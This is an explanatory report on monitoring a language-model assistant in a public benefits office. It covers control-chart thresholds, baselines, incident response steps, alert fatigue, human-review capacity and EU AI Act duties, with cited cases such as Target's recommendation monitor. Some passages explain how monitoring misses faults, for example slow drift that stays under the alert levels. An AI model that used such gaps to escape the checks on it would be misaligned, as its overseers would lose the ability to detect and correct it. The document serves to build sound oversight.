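A simple trend rule raises an alert after eight consecutive values on the same side of the baseline. *Diagnostic Stewardship to Optimize Blood Culture*, a hospital study, used eight consecutive months below the baseline as evidence of a lasting fall. If each value is equally likely to be above or below the baseline, the chance that a given eight values are all below it is 1 in 256. With weekly data, the rule needs eight weeks of values, so a cumulative-sum chart will often raise an alert sooner.

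The override rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a fall may mean that caseworkers have stopped checking the system's output or that the software has stopped recording overrides. Drops in usage were informative at the Mayo Clinic, where the weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, somebody had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm.

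A slow fall in overrides can go undetected even when the alert has a lower limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested monitoring at two British hospital trusts, where radiology staff accepted or rejected an AI system's reading of chest X-rays. At one trust, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The trend was statistically significant, but none of the four readers crossed the control limits on their individual charts. The rise could reflect automation bias or justified trust, and the study had no correct answers with which to distinguish them.

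### Control limits for a rate

The usual limits for a rate are three standard errors on either side of the baseline:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of decisions in the period. For an override rate of 8% and 2,500 decisions, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, so the limits are 6.4% and 9.6%. If nothing changes, about one in 370 values (0.27%) will fall outside the limits by chance, as *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* notes. A weekly signal would therefore give one false alarm about every seven years.

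Small segments have much wider limits.

| Decisions counted | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (whole office, one week) | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| 400 (one segment, four weeks) | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| 100 (one segment, one week) | None | 16.1% |

With 100 decisions, the formula puts the lower limit just below zero, so there would be no alarm even if caseworkers stopped overriding altogether. The upper limit would also miss a doubling of the rate to 16% in more than half of weeks. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, describes an alternative that sets limits from a chosen probability. At a true rate of 8%, the chance of no overrides in 100 decisions is only about 1 in 4,200, so the office could reasonably treat a week with no overrides as grounds for an alert.

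Counting over a longer window also helps detect a sustained rise. If the segment's override rate rises to 13%, a one-week check has about a 15% chance of detecting it each week, compared with about 70% for a four-week window once all four weeks reflect the higher rate. But a four-week window can miss a short fault. If the rate doubles for one week and then recovers, the four-week average rises only to about 10%, below the limit of 12.1%.

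Pooling similar segments gives narrower limits without a longer window. Five segments of 100 decisions each would have joint limits of 4.4% and 11.6%. Pooling works well for a fault that affects all five segments. If the rate doubles in only one, the pooled rate rises to 9.6%, which probably triggers no alarm, so the office may not discover the fault until it spreads or somebody complains. The office could monitor both the pooled weekly rate, to catch widespread faults, and a four-week rate for each segment, to catch faults in one segment.

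The formula assumes that decisions are independent and equally likely to be overridden. In practice, staff absences and changes in the mix of claims make weekly rates vary more than the formula predicts. If the office's normal weeks have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point instead of 0.54, the limits of 6.4% and 9.6% will cause a false alarm in about one week in ten. The office should therefore also calculate the standard deviation of its own baseline weeks and use the larger of the two figures. Here, that would give limits of 5% and 11%.

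### False alarms, costs and capacity

A well-chosen limit on one signal causes few false alarms, but the office tracks many signals. Checking 20 signals in each of ten segments every week makes 200 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the office will get two false alarms a week on average, or about 100 a year. If the signals are related, the false alarms will arrive in clusters, but the average will be the same.

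Wider limits cause fewer false alarms but make real changes harder to detect. The table assumes that all 200 checks set their limits at the same distance from the baseline, and that the office-wide override rate rises from 8% to 10%.

| Distance from baseline | False alarms per week | Limits for the office-wide override rate | Chance of detecting the rise in its first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 9.1 | 6.9% to 9.1% | 93% |
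| 2.58 standard errors | 2.0 | 6.6% to 9.4% | 85% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.5 | 6.4% to 9.6% | 74% |
| 3.48 standard errors | 0.1 | 6.1% to 9.9% | 57% |

The choice of threshold depends partly on how many alerts staff can investigate. Suppose an investigation takes six hours and the monitoring team has 12 hours a week. False alarms would use up all of that time with a threshold of 2.58 standard errors, but only about three hours a week with a threshold of three, leaving the rest for real faults. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found that, in simulations of disease surveillance, the most sensitive methods gave enough false alarms to overwhelm the epidemiologist investigating them, while the methods with the fewest false alarms missed most outbreaks.

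The choice also depends on what a missed fault would cost. An investigation is worthwhile if

chance that the alert is real × cost of missing the fault > cost of the investigation

If a missed fault in disability refusals would take 90 hours to correct, a six-hour investigation is worthwhile when at least one alert in 15 is real. For a fault in the tone of letters that takes eight hours to correct, at least three alerts in four would have to be real. The office should therefore set tighter limits for disability refusals than for tone. Staff hours alone understate the harm of a wrong refusal, because the claimant also goes without money.

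Tests on past data can show how many faults each threshold would have missed. In *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), raising an alert threshold from 1 to 2 avoided 1,674 false alarms but missed 1,588 more real declines. The higher threshold would be better only if a false alarm did at least 95% as much harm as a missed decline, which seems unlikely in most settings. The paper does not recommend a universal threshold because the relative harm of these errors differs between deployments.

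Thresholds can change after an alert. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a system that penalizes each alert but becomes temporarily more sensitive after one. This makes sense because a second unusual result is more likely to be real if the first one was. Another option is to set separate warning and stop thresholds, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends for diagnostic software, so that a mild deviation doesn't trigger the same response as a dangerous one.

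### Warning and critical levels at Target

*MOSS* describes a two-level system that the American retailer Target has used for over six months to check its product recommendations. Every four hours, the system samples products, favouring those with the most traffic. OpenAI's o3 model scores each recommendation from 1 to 10 based on the product's title, the titles of the recommended items and the purpose of the recommendation, such as finding a substitute. The system flags scores of 3 or below.

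The system then makes two comparisons for each type of recommendation. The first looks for sudden changes and the second for slow decline.

| Comparison | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run with the past 7 days | Average score falls by 1.5 points, or flagged share rises by 15 percentage points | 2.5 points, or 25 percentage points |
| Past 7 days with the past 30 days | 1 point, or 10 percentage points | 2 points, or 20 percentage points |

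A sudden rise of 2 points in the average score also triggers an alert, because it is more likely to come from a data fault than from a real improvement. The system sends no alerts for a new judge or recommendation type until it has three days of history, to avoid meaningless alerts.

Target confirmed two defects the system had found. One was a calculation error that affected less popular products in a few categories. The other filled gaps in recommendations with unsuitable items, such as an adult horror novel alongside a children's board book. In a test on 99 products, newer algorithms cut the flagged share from 41.6% to 9.8%. In a separate review, experts judged 98 of 116 alerts worth acting on, although those alerts came from an earlier prompt and a stricter cut-off.

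These results are good evidence that flagging individual recommendations is useful, but they provide little evidence about where to set the warning and critical levels. The paper doesn't credit the drift checks with finding either defect. It calls the levels initial heuristics chosen by the operators and leaves their false-alarm rates and detection delays for future work.

Target uses a version of its prompt that flagged 20.3% of recommendations in a labelled test, compared with 24.1% for the original, partly because its reviewers could keep up with the smaller number. But the new version caught 58% of bad recommendations, down from 75%. Judging from the reported figures, about 13 of the 16 flags it removed were correct, so a shorter queue alone doesn't show that a threshold has improved. The new prompt did reduce false alarms for the most common type of recommendation, so the change may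 still have been worthwhile.

### How baselines go wrong

An alert limit is reliable only if the system was working acceptably during the reference period. Suppose the benefits office uses 12 weeks to set its baseline, and a faulty letter template pushed the override rate to 14% in three of them. Those weeks raise the average from 8% to 9.5% and the upper limit from 9.6% to 11.3%, so a later rise to 10% would usually go unnoticed. The office should leave out weeks with known faults and use the senior caseworker's sample to check that decisions in the remaining weeks were acceptable.

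Seasonal changes can make a sound baseline misleading. If more self-employed people apply every January, overrides may rise even though the assistant works as well as before. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested several alarms on seven and a half years of Ethiopian data. Alarms with a very short baseline caught most outbreaks but gave many false alerts, because normal seasonal rises triggered them too. Versions of another method that accounted for the season gave far fewer false alerts.

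*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes a method of this kind used by the UK Health Security Agency. The method estimates the expected number of cases from the previous five years, adjusts for season and long-term trend, and gives less weight to past outbreaks. An office with a new assistant won't have five years of data. Until it has at least one full year, it can adjust for the mix of claims by reweighting and treat seasonal alerts with some caution.

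A moving baseline adapts to gradual changes, but this can hide a decline that should trigger an alert. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* (Serafini, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used daily treatment numbers, operating hours and cancellations to detect breakdowns of ten radiotherapy machines. Baselines shorter than 30 days were unstable and caused more false alarms, while those longer than 60 days were less sensitive to lasting changes. A 45-day baseline worked best, catching 70% of the breakdowns in the clinics' logs. Of the 151 days it flagged, 128 matched a logged breakdown. The team apparently chose the 45-day baseline using the data it was tested on, so the method may do less well on new data.

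The baseline should not include the day under test, and Serafini and colleagues excluded it. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a method that also excludes the two days before the day under test, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the baseline.

Neither precaution is enough to catch a slow decline. Target's 30-day comparison sets the average for the past 7 days against the average for the past 30, and the midpoints of those periods are only 11.5 days apart. If the flagged share rises steadily by 5 percentage points a week, the two averages will differ by only about 8 points, below the warning level of 10. The share could go from 28% to 58% in six weeks without triggering this rule. The score rule would also miss a steady fall in the average score of up to about 0.6 points a week.

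The benefits office should therefore keep a fixed baseline from the period when it approved the assistant, alongside any moving baseline. It can use the moving baseline to find sudden faults and the fixed one to see how far performance has fallen since approval.

Naveed and colleagues recommend testing provisional thresholds on a later period than the one used to set them, and reviewing them whenever the system or its operating conditions change. They also suggest learning from confirmed and dismissed alerts, and from a sample of cases that raised no alert. The sample matters because staff see every false alarm but may never hear of a missed fault, so if they adjust thresholds only in response to alerts, they will tend to keep loosening them.

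## What should happen when a threshold is crossed?

After an alert, staff have to find out whether anything is wrong, and claimants may be getting wrong decisions in the meantime. The benefits office should decide in advance who does what and who can stop the assistant. It has no standard procedure to copy, since Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. The sequence below is a reasonable starting point, and the office would adjust the deadlines to suit its own work.

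| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the data | Analyst on duty | 2 hours | See counts, rule results and the list of changes |
| Contain the risk | Duty manager | Same day, or at once if the harm could be serious | Hold letters, require second reviews, suspend the assistant |
| Assign a named reviewer | Head of monitoring | Same day | Release staff from other work |
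| Sample cases | Named reviewer | 3 working days | Open cases, with approval |
| Find the cause | Named reviewer and provider | 5 working days | Obtain logs and version details from the provider |
| Decide | Head of the office | 1 day after the findings | Keep, restrict, roll back or withdraw the assistant, and lift a suspension |
| Correct past decisions | Senior caseworker | Start within 5 working days, finish by a published date | Reopen decisions that nobody appealed |
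| Record the result | Named reviewer | 5 working days after the decision | Close the incident, with a second signature |

The analyst checks the data first because the alert itself may be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant for patients being admitted that also goes off when an outpatient clinician opens a record. The analyst can check whether the rule set changed or records are missing, and can review a few flagged cases to see whether they really have the fault.

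If the analyst can't rule out serious harm within two hours, the duty manager should treat the alert as real. The duty manager should be able to suspend the assistant without asking the provider or a committee, but only the head of the office should be able to restart it. An unnecessary suspension delays some decisions, but suspending the assistant too late can leave people without money they are owed.

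The reviewer's judgement also needs checking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) cites a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the disagreements between them turned out to be human errors. When the reviewer and the assistant disagree about a sampled claim, a second person should decide who was right before the office counts the disagreement as a fault.

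### Reviewing one case or the whole system

Reviewers can check whether one decision was right (a case review) and whether the same fault affects other decisions (a system review), but some signals call for only one of these.

| Signal | Review of the case | Review of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a stated ground | Always, before the letter goes out | If several occur close together |
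| Appeal or complaint | Always | If the reversal rate leaves its limits, or several people report the same problem |
| Override | Only in a sample, since a caseworker has already decided the claim | If the rate rises or falls outside its limits |
| Flag from the judge model | For the worst scores | If the corrected rate leaves its limits |
| Change in the mix of claims | None, since no single claim is at fault | Label a sample to see whether errors have risen |
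| Unannounced model version | None at first | Always, by rerunning the test claims |

A case review should also be able to trigger a system review. If a caseworker corrects a wrong savings total and tells nobody, the system may make the same error for the next claimant.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a general framework for human oversight. It describes oversight as a loop in which staff monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch what the intervention changes. The loop runs in at least three layers, which the paper illustrates with software that helps radiologists interpret scans.

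| Layer | What people watch | Example of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs | A radiologist corrects one patient's report |
| Systemic | Patterns across many outputs | A designer notices drift and retrains the model |
| Compliance | Whether use meets rules and contracts | A compliance officer orders retraining after patient reports |

People in one layer can pass a problem to those in another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can correct each report but can't retrain the model. In the paper's example, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.

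The framework also lists what can stop the loop from working. Staff may lack the right information, fail to notice it or misread it. Even if they recognise a problem, they may lack the authority or skill to act, or have no workable option. The benefits office could use this list to test its own plan, for instance by checking whether the duty manager knows how to suspend the assistant on a Friday evening.

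The framework came out of a five-day seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and other fields, held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in mid-2025. They turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is a good reason to name one reviewer. The exercise shows that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but it didn't test whether organisations that use the framework catch more errors or cause less harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

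### Choosing a proportionate response

The office can choose between responses of increasing severity.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching, such as daily counts | A small breach with no sign of harm | Any fault continues |
| Mandatory second review | Staff can recognise the fault, and it affects a known group of claims | It takes staff time and depends on their attention |
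| Return to an earlier version | The breach began soon after a change | The old version has its own faults and may no longer be available |
| Suspension, with staff deciding claims by hand | The harm is serious, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | Claimants wait longer |

The office does not have to work through these in order. If letters are going to the wrong addresses, it should suspend the letters immediately. It can also suspend the assistant for one type of claim and keep using it for the rest.

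The office needs to prepare for deciding claims without the assistant. Suppose it has 50 caseworkers who each work 35 hours a week, and a claim takes an hour by hand. They can decide 1,750 claims a week, so a full suspension would add 750 claims to the backlog every week. The office should decide beforehand which claims to handle first, such as those from people with no other income. It should also have staff decide some claims unaided in normal weeks, because people who rely on a system can lose the skills they need to work without it.

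### Working through an incident

On Monday 14 September 2026, the office's weekly report shows that 100 of the previous week's 2,500 outputs (4%) quoted a passage that was not in the claim file. The usual rate is 1%, and the upper control limit is 1.6%. The override rate is still 8%.

By 10:30, the analyst has confirmed that the rule set is unchanged and no records are missing. The analyst opens ten of the failures and finds real misquotations in seven. The duty manager sets the software to hold every new output that fails the check until a second caseworker has compared the quotation with the file. This adds about 20 checks a day, which the office can manage. At noon, the head of monitoring names a reviewer who didn't work on any of the claims.

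The reviewer and a colleague examine all 100 failures and a random 150 of the 2,400 outputs that passed. At ten minutes per output, this takes about 42 hours, or three days for two people.

| Finding | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Failed, but the quotation was correct and a scan had split a word | 22 |
| Failed, with different wording but the same meaning | 60 |
| Failed, with a changed meaning that led to a wrong recommendation | 18 |
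| Passed, with a quotation that misrepresented the file | 0 of 150 examined |

Caseworkers had caught only 3 of the 18 wrong recommendations, so 15 wrong decisions went out. Catching all 18 would have raised the override rate by less than one percentage point, leaving it well within its limits, so the steady rate was not evidence that caseworkers were catching the errors.

The 150 passes examined were clean, but some of the other 2,250 could still have the fault. If 2% of passes had it, the chance of picking 150 without it would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as about 2%, or 48 of the 2,400 passes. Examining 600 passes without finding the fault would lower that limit to 0.5%, or 12 passes. These figures cover only misquotation. The reviewers will probably notice some wrong recommendations with other causes, and they should report these but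 count them separately.

The office then finds the cause in the version fields. On 7 September, the provider updated the search software, which began condensing files of more than 20 pages before sending them to the model. The assistant quoted the condensed text as if it were the original. All 78 misquotations came from these long files, and another 522 long files had passed the check. A random sample of 150 passes would include only about 33 of those, so it provides little evidence about the group most at risk. The office examines the remaining 489 or so, which takes about 80 more hours, and finds four more wrong decisions.

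On Thursday, the head of the office restores the earlier version of the search software and has staff rerun the test claims. The second review of failed quotations continues until the failure rate has stayed below 1.6% for two weeks. The senior caseworker also checks long files decided since Monday and reopens the 19 wrong decisions from the first week. Fourteen were refusals, and the office pays those claimants from the original date without waiting for them to appeal. It takes legal advice on the five wrong grants.

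The incident record gives the times, people, samples, cause, decision and corrections. It also lists two changes: adding long files to the weekly test claims and requiring the provider to announce updates to the search software. The law may also require a report to a regulator.

Holding only the failed outputs was enough here because the rule identified most of the faulty ones. If the random sample of passed outputs had contained several misquotations, the office could not have relied on the rule and should have stopped using the assistant on long files.

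### Ten months from warning to pause

An Australian benefits case shows what can happen without deadlines or a clear duty to contain the risk. The country's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss required tasks, using a largely automated system based on rules rather than a language model. The law had said that officials "must" reduce or cancel payments after repeated failures. In April 2022, a new law changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider each person's circumstances, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically.

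The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, traces the delay. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023. The employment department took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The system cut off another 45 people under a separate provision, which the department didn't pause until 24 September. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice and had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers.

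Quality checks in two agencies missed the error, partly because staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. Drift alerts would probably have missed it too, because only the law had changed. A credible warning from a lawyer, claimant or caseworker should therefore trigger the same response as a threshold breach.

Correcting the decisions took even longer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the original error affected 964 people. The department first contacted them on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause, and 604 had received repayments by 1 December. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people had to find old evidence and make a separate claim for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing. The initial letters didn't say when the wrongful cancellation had happened. The department could have made the process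 fairer by explaining each decision and asking about all the losses at once.

The pause also did not extend to everything connected to the system. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, a letter still warned that another missed task might lead to cancellation. When the benefits office suspends a process, it should check its standard letters, website and staff instructions on the same day.

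Restarting after a pause also requires evidence. On 19 October 2026, the department announced that cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, objects in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the department has not adequately shown how it will prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. An office could answer such objections more easily if it published its conditions for restarting when it announced the pause.

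### Alert fatigue

A response plan is of little use if staff stop taking alerts seriously. People respond less to alerts when they receive too many, especially uninformative ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The best measurements of it come from medicine, where each alert concerns a single patient, so they are only indirect evidence about teams that monitor AI systems.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. People may have too much information to sort through (overload), or they may gradually stop noticing a familiar alert (desensitisation). The study covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

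Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Responses to new reminders did not decline over time, but that test covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may still matter in some settings.

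These are associations, and clinicians with more reminders may also have had more complicated patients. The same caution applies to a survey of British nurses cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10.

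Cutting useless alerts seems to help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. Alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted the system more readily, though this alone doesn't show that patients were safer.

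The benefits office should combine alerts that probably share a cause. In the September incident, the quotation check, the judge model and several segments might all have raised alerts about the same fault. One incident with one owner is easier to handle than eight separate messages. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends removing low-value alerts, sending the rest to the right role, and tracking how quickly people respond to alerts and whether they can act on them.

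### Can human review keep up?

Critics object that human review becomes a formality or cannot keep up with a system that works faster than people can read. Much of the recent evidence comes from software development, where reviewers approve or reject proposed code changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

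The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the loss of human review caused no obvious sharp drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The study gives strong evidence that human review can decline as workload grows, but weaker evidence about how much harm follows.

Individual reviewers may also become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

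Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. That inference is rather weak, since better code would also need fewer comments, and the study didn't measure whether the code had improved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects from 224 organisations, changes made with AI were typically less likely to receive human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

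The objection is therefore serious, but it applies most strongly to plans that require people to read everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure gets past reviewers. A few changes to the plan can reduce the problem.

**Limited queues.** If three incidents arrive each week and the monitoring team can investigate only two, ten will be waiting after ten weeks. A limit on the queue helps only if reaching it has a consequence. When the queue is full, the head of the office should restrict the assistant to fewer types of claim until the team catches up. Otherwise, staff will either skim the cases or leave them waiting. He et al. recommend planning review capacity, setting targets for depth of review as well as coverage, and deciding in advance which work can go ahead without human review.

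**Independent reviewers.** *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (2026) found that auditors of mental health notes changed their pass rates on several items after they began seeing AI recommendations. The study can't show whether their judgements got worse, but it supports having reviewers decide before they see the assistant's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, removing targets that reward volume and excluding people who benefit from approval. Yu and colleagues also recommend auditing long runs of approvals by one person. The office can keep using seeded cases as well. Independent reviewers can still miss the same error if they share an assumption, as two separate Australian agencies did when both misjudged the law.

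**Automatic containment before review** is the most convincing response when a fixed rule can identify the fault, because protection starts before anyone is free to investigate. It can't contain a fault that no check detects, such as the Australian cancellations. False alarms can also cause harm. In the September incident, 22 of the 100 flagged quotations were correct, and holding a correct grant would delay somebody's payment. The office could continue existing payments while it reviews a proposed cancellation, and alert a manager if any hold lasts more than two working days.

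Publishing how long incidents take to close would make a ten-month delay harder to overlook. But there is little direct evidence that it improves investigations, and staff under pressure to meet a target may close incidents too early. The office should therefore publish separate times for containing the risk, finding the cause and correcting past decisions, along with the age of the oldest open incident and the share of closed incidents it had to reopen.

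## What do laws and official guidance require?

EU law and official US guidance tell many organisations to monitor their AI systems, but they set almost no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate. The benefits office would have to choose most of the signals and thresholds itself under any of these rules. The rules are more specific about who must monitor, whom to inform about a problem, and when to stop using a system.

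### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The benefits office's assistant would almost certainly be high-risk if the office were in the EU. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

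| Duty | Who owes it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The provider builds in logging, and each side keeps the logs it controls | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider designs for it, and the deployer assigns the people | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system |
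| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, report risks and suspend a system that presents one |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Report to the national authority, usually within 15 days |

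The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must include when the system was used and who checked the result. The office could therefore comply without recording every field in the earlier sample record.

Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The Polish clerks had the power to override an algorithm, but they would probably not have met this standard because they lacked time and feared repercussions for using that power.

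A deployer can also become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Under the legal definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Correcting a typo in the assistant's instructions would not qualify, but using the assistant to detect fraud might.

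### Passing data from deployer to provider

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to have a monitoring plan and to collect performance data "actively and systematically". The data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider where relevant. Neither article sets a format, a schedule or a list of signals, so the provider and deployer have to settle these in their contract.

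The benefits office could send its provider a monthly table of overrides, confirmed errors and reversals for each system version, with coded reasons. The provider could then compare offices and see whether a new version caused the same fault everywhere.

A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the deployer must itself report the incident if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

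The provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider that rolls back a faulty version should therefore keep a copy of it.

A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The misquotations in the office's September incident caused 19 wrong decisions in a week, but they probably do not meet this definition. A fault that made the assistant refuse disabled claimants more often than others with equally good claims would be more likely to meet it. The European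 Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for authorities, but the reports will cover few of the ordinary errors that an office finds through routine monitoring.

### When the duties apply

The EU postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties in Article 26.

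| Rules | Annex III systems, such as benefits | Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, oversight and deployer monitoring (Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring and serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | Does not apply |

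The amendment doesn't mention Articles 72, 73 and 86, which are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they keep the Act's general starting date. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives only the later dates for high-risk systems, and its list of the rules enforced from August 2026 doesn't include monitoring or incident reports.

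The transitional rule in Article 111 also makes the later dates more plausible. It exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Every high-risk system in use today would qualify. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The benefits office was already using its assistant in March 2026. If it were in the EU, it would therefore have until August 2030 to comply, or less time if the assistant's design changed significantly after 2 December 2027. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, so the office's dated list of versions could become legal evidence.

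Article 72(3) originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Under the amendment, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and the amendment's preamble describes the template as voluntary. The Annex III rules apply only three months after that deadline, so an organisation that waited for the template could not collect the full year of baseline data needed to account for seasonal changes before the rules apply.

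### Rights to contest a decision

Three EU laws help people challenge automated decisions, but only one requires organisations to publish appeal statistics.

| Law | What the affected person gets | Published appeal statistics |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Safeguards against solely automated decisions, typically including human intervention and a chance to contest | Not required |
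| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint to the online platform, which software alone may not decide | Complaints, reversals and median decision times |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, as would be usual for decisions about benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

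Article 22 may apply to the benefits office even though a caseworker signs every decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An office whose caseworkers catch few seeded errors would have trouble showing that people really make its decisions, so its monitoring results could affect which rights claimants have.

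Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person helped make. It applies to most kinds of Annex III system, when a deployer relies on the system's output for a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations", according to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The office would need its provenance records to provide them.

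An explanation doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an AlgoSoc commentary, the right to explanation is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. The office would not learn from either law how many of its decisions were wrong, so it needs its own records of appeals, which claimants bring under national benefits law.

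The platform appeal figures discussed earlier come from reporting under the Digital Services Act. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The resulting statistics are usable, but they don't support a reliable ranking of platforms.

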